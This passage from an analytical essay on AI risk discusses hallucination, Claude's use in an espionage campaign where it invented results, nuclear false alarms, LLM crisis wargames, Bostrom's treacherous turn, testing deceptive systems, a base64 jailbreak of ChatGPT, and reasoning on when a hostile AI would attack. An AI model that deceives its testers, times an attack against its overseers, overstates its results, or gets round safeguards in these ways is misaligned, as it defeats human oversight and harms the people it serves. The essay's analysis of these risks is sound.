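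If that is the main reason, models that know more should be more truthful when asked to argue a case. The best evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study by some of the same researchers. They had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, then rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

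When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were reliably more accurate, which supports Marcus. The pattern did not hold among the companies' own models, which had each been trained differently. In one experiment, GPT-4.5 made false claims more than 30% of the time, about as often as a far smaller open model. The rate for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points lower.

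Instructions also made a large difference. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. With that instruction, the model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. This fits Marcus's picture of a fluent system that keeps producing plausible claims after it has run out of sound ones, though the study can't show that this happened inside the model.

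The researchers also told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher than when it was told to use facts, and it was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims did not increase persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think the falsehoods are more likely a by-product of arguing persuasively than the reason the arguments persuade.

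None of this compares well-grounded and poorly grounded models given the same order to lie, which would be the proper test of Marcus's claim. The claim itself also has a problem, because recognizing a false sentence and declining to write it are separate abilities, and better grounding supplies only the ability to recognize it. A press officer who knows the facts can still lie, and probably lies better because he knows which statements the audience can check. Developers have to train a model to decline, and somebody else may be able to undo that training. Marcus's claim therefore explains accidental falsehoods well, but deliberate propaganda less well.

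### An espionage campaign with invented results

Hackers need more from a model than propagandists do, since a break-in has to work. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group directed the agent at about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

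Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. These errors hindered the attackers, who had to check every result, and Anthropic considers them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had the same problem with ChatGPT, which invented court cases. They cited the cases without checking them, and the judge fined them. The attackers could continue because they checked the AI's output. A spy service can also tolerate failure against most of its targets, but a security firm that tested thirty clients' defences, completed only a handful of the tests and included invented findings in its reports would soon lose its clients.

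The harm still came from Claude's successes, not its incompetence, and the attackers needed only a few successes because they could tolerate failure. A much weaker model would have invented results too, but it probably couldn't have carried out most of an intrusion. The attackers' sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified over the next ten days and notified the organisations affected.

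Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see what the group did in Claude but not what it did elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that critics in the security field were sceptical. When Anthropic describes Claude doing the work of a team of hackers, it is also, in a way, advertising Claude. Its admission that Claude made things up is more credible because it runs against the company's interest.

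### Where a long chain protects

Causing some harms requires many correct steps in a row, and each failure wastes days and is hard to diagnose. Biological weapons are the example that worries governments most. Language models do well on written biology tests, so researchers at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether they also help beginners with laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core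 sequence.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) without them. The models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with the models first requested materials sooner but did not request the right ones more often. Over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

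Participants could repeat a task as often as they liked, so by the first formula persistence should have helped. But each try could take days, and a beginner may not know which step went wrong or which piece of advice to distrust. A model that made an error on one try may also well have repeated it on the next.

The group without models failed just as often, so the models' errors don't fully explain the failures. Laboratory work was difficult enough to stop most people, and the models weren't reliable enough to remove that difficulty. They did help a little. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the stage. For growing cells, the success rate was 69% with models and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success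 on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was also too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. At the actual completion rates, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants were beginners, who may not have known how to get the best out of a model, and Hong and colleagues say their result shouldn't serve as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

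The models date from mid-2025, and this kind of protection can disappear quickly. In the table, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% more than doubles the chance of completing a 20-step task, from 36% to 82%. Even if one year's models are too error-prone to help a terrorist, the next year's may not be.

### Misuse that depends on skill

Persuasion experiments from 2026 are harder to reconcile with the view that AI is stupid but dangerous. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models against ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

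The human debaters moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI average. Eight hours of coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

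Speed and volume seem to explain most of the advantage. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

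The ability that helps an AI raise money for children would also help a swindler. False statements harm propaganda much less than weak persuasion does. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. A campaigner can accept failing to persuade the other 52%, but still has good reason to want a more persuasive system. Eliminating hallucination wouldn't remove the danger, because a campaign can mislead people with carefully selected true facts. Some of the models were already more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A model's weaknesses can explain the invented court cases, but not all misuse.

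The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in a typed conversation about politics, which few people would do with a stranger's chatbot at home. When the researchers contacted participants from the three opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Someone who wanted to change minds for longer might have to keep talking to the same people, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

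## Whether incompetent systems could cause a catastrophe

A deleted database or an invented court case usually hurts one company or one client at a time. Some critics warn that incompetent AI could also cause a catastrophe. That word can mean at least three things: a very large number of local harms; a disaster that kills very many people or disables something they depend on, such as the power supply; or human extinction.

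Local harms can add up to a disaster if they happen at the same time, but not just by becoming more common. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use AI to set drug doses, and the AI breaks down at each hospital on 1% of days. If every hospital has its own system and the breakdowns are unrelated, about 100 hospitals have one on an ordinary day, and practically never more than 150. If they all share one system that breaks down everywhere at once, no hospital has a breakdown on 99 days out of 100, and all 10,000 have one on the remaining day. Both arrangements average 100 breakdowns a day, but only the shared system can leave patients with no unaffected hospital to go to.

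An incompetent system can also cause a disaster without being widespread, if it controls something so powerful that one error is enough.

### Weapons and stupid operators

Marcus's idiot with the nuclear codes could give a disastrous order without being clever, because other people have already built the missiles, kept them ready and trained crews to fire them. The example is much less useful for judging how likely the disaster is, which depends on how an idiot would get the codes. Governments guard them far more carefully than PocketOS guarded its token. Marcus thought that a nuclear war or a deliberately spread pathogen might not literally wipe people out, so he was describing a disaster rather than extinction.

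Six years earlier, Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Edinburgh, had made a fuller case in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He argued that AI is a threat when it is too dumb rather than too smart. The successful systems of the time did one thing extremely well and nothing else. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion but couldn't move the pieces on a board. People who see a machine beat a champion tend to assume that it is clever in general, so they trust it outside its area. For example, they might rely on a diagnostic program when a patient has a disease it wasn't built to recognise, and it would recommend the wrong treatment.

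Bundy thought such mistakes threatened individuals, and could threaten humanity only if people were stupid enough to let dumb machines unleash weapons of mass destruction on their own. He was thinking of the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller promoted in 1983. Satellites would have detected a Soviet missile launch, and X-ray lasers in space would have destroyed the missiles within seconds, leaving no time for a person to approve the response. Nuclear explosions would have powered Teller's lasers, so a false alarm could have set off nuclear bombs in space.

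Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that would start the war the system was supposed to prevent. He recalls that British Ministry of Defence scientists working on the project admitted they agreed. The Americans eventually replaced the plan with more modest ones. Bundy credits the critics, although the cost and the end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much.

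His description of AI fits Deep Blue better than it fits a language model, which can attempt almost any task that involves text. But this breadth may make the misjudgement he feared more common, because a system that answers every question gives its users little sign of which tasks it does badly.

### False alarms that people caught

Bundy mentions that earlier warning systems had reacted to a moonrise and a flock of geese. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes a moon-related alarm from 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Officers quickly understood that the report was false. From 1972, NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, linked its sensors through a computer network, which produced more serious alarms.

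On 9 November 1979, simulation software made screens at NORAD and two other command centres show a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also says a technician was at fault. The National Security Archive calls the newspaper version a distortion. NORAD was using the simulation to test its computers, and it passed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. Officers called off the alert because the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles showed nothing.

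Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* relies on an American diplomatic account from the time, which reported that checks exposed the error in less than six minutes and that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that crews of Minuteman nuclear missiles received preliminary launch warnings. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes made public in 2020 cast doubt on whether Brzezinski's famous phone call happened that night, or at all.

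A faulty 46-cent chip apparently caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers sent out routine messages that normally gave the number of missiles launched as 000. The fault changed some zeros to twos, so the messages reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors showed nothing unusual and commanders took no further action. NORAD kept the computers running to find the fault, and on 6 June they produced the same warning. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, records that some bomber crews started their engines again, but that officers contained the alarm at a lower level than before. When NORAD tested the suspect chip, engineers could not make it fail again.

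The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

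None of these alarms involved a language model, but they support part of the critics' case, because trivial faults led bomber crews to start their engines within minutes. They also support the reply that people catch such errors, because each time somebody checked the alarm against other evidence. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, warned the president to expect more false alerts but said that human safeguards left "no chance" of irretrievable action.

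The record doesn't show that an alarm could never lead to war. After four serious alarms without a war, the chance that the next one would lead to war could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. After a hundred, that limit would fall to 3%. Even if each alarm had only a 1% chance of leading to war, one serious alarm a year would mean a 63% chance of at least one war in a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

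How people respond to a false alarm also depends on the circumstances. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that tensions were low in November 1979, which made officers sceptical from the start. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that they might have gone further during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Relations were much worse in September 1983, and the response to that alarm depended heavily on the judgement of one officer, Stanislav Petrov. His distrust of the satellites helped him, so an AI warning system with a better record might be more dangerous when it failed.

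### Language models in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model is therefore more likely to help write a leader's briefing than to launch a missile. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested what models might recommend. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of which describe a crisis. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied the country the model advised, raised the pressure in some prompts by adding sentences, and shuffled the options. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times.

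In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended use in less than 2% of its answers. The country being advised mattered more than the sentences added to increase pressure. The average rate was 31% when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, while the added sentences raised a model's rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

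The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from such mixed prompts, so a general who got one of those answers might well have gotten different advice by asking again. But greater consistency didn't always mean fewer nuclear recommendations. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

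Inconsistent advice is unreliable, but these figures don't show how much of it was bad. The scenarios have no correct answers, and a nuclear threat may fit a country's real doctrine, as it does for Pakistan. The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, so nobody knows whether human experts would have been more consistent. The models also chose from a fixed list, which leaves out much of what an adviser might suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. All the prompts were in English, and Jensen and colleagues note that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found some models much less likely to recommend a strike when they reasoned in Japanese.

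Other researchers have let models play out whole crises. Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play rival leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both players chose from a list of 30 actions without knowing the other's choice. Every model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

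All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's games, but a model chose it only once. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident turned both into all-out war. The same accident during a diplomatic protest would probably have done little harm.

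Payne reports that the models misled and often correctly predicted their opponents, so the results fit a skilled but reckless adviser at least as well as an incompetent one. The models' instructions may also explain some of the escalation. In War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, the designers of another wargame report that AI players found ways out of a border crisis in two versions of the game and used nuclear weapons only in a third, after the designers had told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers played each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let players write their own moves, so they can't say which factor mattered.

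A model could also help start a war without recommending one. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical repeat of the 1979 false alarm in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from a military exercise, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. During this process, the label marking the strike as fictional is lost. An officer then sees three reports that agree and look independent, although all of them come from one invented event. In 1979, officers had independent evidence against the alarm from radars and satellites.

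### What the written scenarios assume

The short story "Slopworld 2035" imagines a society that relies on bad AI. A company called Vastum replaces its architects with a chatbot whose buildings are terrible but cheap. Other firms replace doctors and teachers in the same way. Technology companies control most of the media and many politicians own shares in these companies, so experts who object are ignored. Planes crash and power cuts spread. An AI enthusiast in charge of military reform then gets an AI warning system connected to the nuclear launch system. The warning system mistakes a large group of balloons for missiles, and the resulting war returns the survivors to Stone Age conditions.

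Of the AI's many mistakes in the story, the one that starts the war resembles the 1960 false alarm caused by the moonrise. It is fatal because people have removed the officer who could have ignored it and rely instead on more than a million hours of simulated tests. Even a million hours without a failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one failure about every 38 years. Testers also can't learn how the system will react to balloons from a simulation that has none. The story's author considers this scenario very unlikely, partly because the public already distrusts technology companies and would probably demand regulation long before events went that far. But the author argues that it has an advantage over other doomsday stories because the AI doesn't have to be brilliant or hostile, only convincing enough for people to trust it too much.

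The software developer Matthew Honnibal uses the name "clownpocalypse" for a disaster caused more by carelessness than by a brilliant machine. Programmers discussing the idea have imagined a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, that uses a language model to help it spread. The model could run on ordinary computers or stolen computing power. The worm could fail on most machines and still spread, since each attempt would cost its creator almost nothing. Some programmers object that a model can do only what the software around it allows. That is a good reason to put safeguards in the software, but many people already use agents that can write and run new programs.

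A worm that only filled the internet with junk would cause a huge number of local harms. To cause a disaster, it would have to disable something like the power supply for a long time. That would require either a much more capable model or very poor security at the power companies.

A catastrophe could also begin in food production. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith points out that nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it fairly soon. He thinks people would begin to starve within weeks if the software stopped working after they had lost the ability to repair it. He cites a trial by Anthropic in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming tool scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who wrote the code by hand.

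Smith mostly worries about an AI that sabotages the machines, but an ordinary bug could have the same effect if it hit all of them at once. He considers the scenario unlikely because many companies make AI, so people could ask another company's model to repair what the first one broke. Having 10,000 separate hospital systems offers the same advantage over having a shared one. The advantage would be smaller if rival models tended to make the same mistakes.

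The most far-reaching scenario comes from the forum post that described the agent incident at Meta. Its author complains that most stories about AI taking over assume fairly competent governments, so the storyteller has to invent a brilliant AI to defeat them. Against careless institutions, a system slightly better than people at the relevant work might be enough. In one example, AI systems and human sympathisers develop a dangerous virus together. The work is slow and partly public, but the people who notice have no power, and those in power are busy or have been told not to worry. The AI systems in this example can do original science, so only the human response is incompetent.

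| Scenario | What the AI gets wrong | What people get wrong | How far it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers in space (Bundy) | Detects a launch that never happened | Let it respond without approval | Disaster |
| "Slopworld 2035" | Mistakes balloons for missiles | Dismiss experts and connect it to the launch system | Disaster |
| "Clownpocalypse" | Fails at most attempts to spread | Run agents carelessly and leave computers insecure | Local harms, possibly disaster |
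| Farm software (Noahpinion) | Writes a bug that stops every machine | Forget how to repair it | Disaster |
| Virus developed in the open | Very little | Ignore clear warnings | Possibly extinction |

The two nuclear scenarios depend on an AI error, but that error could do little damage if people had kept the power to stop it. The only scenario that might end in extinction hardly depends on AI errors. Its harm comes from the AI succeeding, so it doesn't support the claim that AI is dangerous because it is stupid.

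### Would people learn, and would anyone survive?

Some readers of the forum post hope that a severe near miss would make organisations more careful. NORAD's false alarms are mixed evidence for this. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, so it had learned something. Its computers still produced three more false alerts within about seven months of the first. Sagan thought officials preferred to blame cheap chips and individual mistakes rather than the design of the whole system.

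A large accident would probably interrupt AI development, which depends on chip factories, electricity and research labs that a disaster could destroy while leaving most people alive. This makes it less likely that incompetent AI would keep causing larger disasters until it became capable enough to kill everyone. The interruption would not prevent a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm, because such a war requires no further progress in AI.

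Another reply is that without superhuman ability, a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely than one that leaves survivors. This is persuasive because people adapt after an accident. If farm machines stop, some people will grow food by hand. A mistaken launch could kill hundreds of millions, and smoke from burning cities might ruin harvests far from any target. But the system that made the mistake would not search for the survivors. A virus could keep spreading among them, so it is a more plausible cause of extinction than a software bug. But people would isolate themselves and develop vaccines, and whoever designed a virus to kill everyone would have to anticipate these defences. An AI that could do most of that work would have to be very capable.

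## The fear of a capable system that outmaneuvers people

Many people who fear AI are worried about a superintelligence that pursues the wrong aim and is capable enough to defeat anyone who tries to stop it, not about AI's mistakes. In this argument, an aim is just an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, so the system doesn't have to be conscious or dislike anybody.

### Behaving well until resistance would fail

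The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Its behaviour improves as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, and it turns on them.

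Bostrom calls this change a treacherous turn. The reasoning behind it has six steps:

1. Developers build a system whose aims differ from the ones they intended.
2. The system can plan, so it chooses actions for their long-term results.
3. It can foresee that people will retrain it or shut it down if they notice its aims.
4. As long as people can stop it, it therefore does best by behaving well.
5. Once it is strong enough that resistance would fail, it can do better by taking what it wants.
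6. Its good behaviour before that point is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

Step 1 doesn't require a malicious programmer. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which looked the same as collecting the coin during training.

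Bostrom describes how a treacherous turn could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that any sufficiently smart AI will develop aims that conflict with ours and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they conclude that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. The book also includes a story of how the disaster might unfold, but Scott Alexander notes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Yudkowsky and Soares present it only as an example.

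A review in Lawfare objects that the book doesn't settle how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong ones would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The objection is fair, because nobody has shown that step 1 is inevitable, and step 5 assumes an enormous advantage over billions of people who would fight back.

Step 4 doesn't always involve deceit. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, points out that a weak system may cooperate because it gains from trading with others, and stop when it can get more by force. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI that aims to make its sponsor happy does so for years by being helpful and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its aim stays the same throughout, and it has no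 plan to hide until that point.

Deceit makes testing much less useful. Suppose that a new system has an 80% chance of being safe, a 15% chance of being openly unsafe and a 5% chance of being unsafe but careful to pass tests. An openly unsafe system fails each test half the time, while a safe or deceptive one always passes. After ten passes, the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 20% to about 6%. A thousand more passes would barely lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the deceptive system. To reduce that risk, testers need a test that the system doesn't recognise as one, or a way to examine its aims without relying on its behaviour.

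Bostrom suggests that an AI might break down on purpose in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it. They would think they had learned something and put more trust in the next system, which might have similar aims. A theory that allows this is compatible with both good behaviour and failure, so its supporters can't cite either as strong evidence for it, though that doesn't make it false.

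### How the two dangers differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies both reliability failures and loss of control as risks from malfunctions, and treats malicious use separately. It defines loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This grouping makes sense because in both cases a system usually does something its makers didn't intend. The fit isn't perfect, since somebody might tell a system to escape control, and then it would be working as instructed.

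The same publication stresses that loss of control would require much greater capabilities than ordinary failures do. A system would also have to be inclined to use them against its overseers, and people would have to run it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. The last condition is largely about access, which Marcus's argument about mediocre AI also depends on. In most other respects, the two dangers are very different:

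| | Harm from error | A capable system with the wrong aims |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm | The system fails at its task | The system succeeds at something people don't want |
| What greater capability does | Usually reduces harm per use, though people may use the system more and check it less | Increases the harm it could do |
| Whether failures show early | Usually, if somebody checks | Perhaps not, because the system has a reason to hide them |
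| Whether people can learn by trial | Yes, unless a single error is catastrophic | Only if early attempts fail |
| Which remedies help | Better accuracy, checking, narrow permissions, undo features | Narrow permissions, tests the system can't recognise, examining its inner workings, not building it |

Developers who want fewer errors have a good reason to build more capable systems, but this could also make the systems better at outmaneuvering people. Narrow permissions help with both problems, since an agent that can't delete files can't do so by mistake or on purpose. They offer less protection against a very capable agent, which might persuade someone to give it the permission.

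### LeCun's house cat

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and for years Meta's best-known AI researcher, thinks this fear is absurd. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that he called an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In 2024, according to TechSpot, he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea was "complete B.S."

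LeCun's reason, as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* relays it, is that current AI can't do several things a cat can: understand roughly how physical things behave, remember what it has learned, reason a little and plan ahead. When a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling systems much smarter than people, LeCun replied that this could wait until people had "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat.

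This is a good objection to the claim that the chatbots of 2024 were about to take over. If a system can't plan, step 2 is false for that system and the rest of the argument doesn't apply. But the objection doesn't apply to harm from error. The Horizon accounting system was far less intelligent than a cat, and more than 900 people were still convicted in cases that relied on its figures.

Two of LeCun's four claims, those about reasoning and planning, now look wrong. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to do without some reasoning ability. Claude Mythos Preview has at least an even chance of completing METR tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and many tasks of that length require planning. The evidence on memory is mixed. An agent can keep notes in files and consult them weeks later, but Summer Yue's email agent lost her most important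 instruction within one session. LeCun's case is strongest for the physical world, since skill with text and code doesn't teach a system to move through a cluttered room. But a system that worked through computers and persuaded people to do the physical work would need that skill less.

LeCun could reply that a model that completes a long programming task is only recombining patterns from its training data. Even if he is right, such a model could still break into people's computers. But this limitation could seriously hinder a plan to overthrow humanity, which would involve many situations unlike anything in the data. The systems of 2026 therefore undermine the cat comparison without showing that any of them could defeat people around the world.

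They are also a reason to doubt LeCun's advice to wait for a design. He said in 2024 that AI lacked these abilities, and within two years it had at least useful versions of some of them. If working out how to control a much smarter system takes longer than that, people who wait for the design will start too late.

### Failing to control weak systems

Today's unreliable AI bears on Lawfare's third question, about what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. In his 2023 essay on mediocre AI, Marcus suggested treating language models as a "dress rehearsal" for more powerful technology. He thought the real issue was control, which people lacked over the models they already had. When some people told him he was worrying about the wrong risk, he answered that we shouldn't stop working on sepsis just because cancer kills more people.

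He was still using the phrase in late 2025. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports his complaint that nobody can really align language models, which hallucinate even when told not to. He blamed this partly on their lack of a world model, an internal representation of how the world works.

That explanation makes the rehearsal less informative about future technology. Marcus agrees with LeCun that language models are an "off-ramp" on the road to general intelligence, so he expects a powerful future system to work differently. If it has the world model that today's systems lack, it may not have the same trouble following instructions. The rehearsal is more informative about people, because many of the same companies and governments may be in charge then. If they give agents broad access now, before they can control them, they may well do it again when the agents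 are stronger.

Alexander had made a more technical argument on Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's release. He described how OpenAI had tried very hard to stop the chatbot from saying offensive or dangerous things. Its main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Users got around it almost at once. For example, ChatGPT would explain how to start a car without a key if someone wrote the request in base 64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. Alexander thought a few rude answers mattered little in themselves, but he was alarmed that leading companies could not control their products, and that people at those companies freely admitted they had no better method ready for smarter systems.

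He also gave an example of how hard it may be to eliminate bad answers this way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, and had to find and penalise 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. If every further 6,000 halved it again, reducing a failure rate of 1% to less than one in a million would take 14 rounds, or 84,000 examples, which a large company could afford to label. But by the start of the last round, only about one response in 800,000 would be bad, so testers would have to go through roughly 5 billion responses to find 6,000 bad ones.

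Even that assumes the model misbehaves where testers can see it. Alexander expected a smart AI to behave well until the police leave, as people have always done. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a later, similar warning from OpenAI. The company wrote in 2023 that its own methods "will not scale to superintelligence" because people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. MIRI has long argued this, but OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to agree.

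Some failures to control a weak system come from its lack of ability and may not recur in a stronger one. An agent with a better memory would probably have kept Yue's instruction. In the Princeton reliability study, each company's most capable models had the best compliance scores. Alexander thought OpenAI's approach might work for its next few products. But he also noticed that ChatGPT could explain very well why it shouldn't do something and then do it, so being able to explain a rule was evidently not enough to make it comply.

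The Princeton result is also what Bostrom's story predicts for this stage, when smarter systems really are safer. Better compliance helps people who use these models today, but it can't show whether the trend will continue once a system can plan around its overseers.

### Would early failures be a warning?

Alexander was less pessimistic than some because he hoped the first failures would be small, "maybe a stray murderbot here or there". People who study AI risk call such events warning shots. The term usually refers to failed attacks by a hostile AI that reveal the danger, though a bad enough accident could also frighten people into acting.

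One reason to expect warning shots is that the most overconfident system will attack first. Suppose 1,000 hostile systems each estimate how long they need to prepare. They actually need 10 years, and their estimates average 10 years with a standard deviation of 2 years. The first attack will come after about three and a half years on average, long before the attacker is ready. With only three systems, it will come after a little over eight years on average.

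This works only if the systems make different mistakes. If the 1,000 systems are copies of three models, copies of the same model will tend to make similar estimates, and the first attack may come much closer to the right time. There may also be no useful warning if a system goes from harmless to unstoppable in a few weeks.

A careful system could wait until it was almost certain to win, but waiting is risky because its developer might replace it, or another AI with different aims might act first. Suppose cooperation gets a system 20% of what it wants, a successful attack gets it everything, and a failed attack gets it nothing. If it expects no better opportunity, it should attack once its chance of winning exceeds 20%. Attacks at those odds would fail almost four times in five, so even a rational system that isn't overconfident could give people a warning by attacking and failing.

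People then have to recognise the warning. The first attacks might be so clumsy that everyone takes them for bugs or ordinary malware, but attacks that kept getting more serious would be much harder to dismiss. People can change course without a worldwide catastrophe, as they did when the Chernobyl accident helped to slow the growth of nuclear power for decades. But their response may also be much smaller. After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

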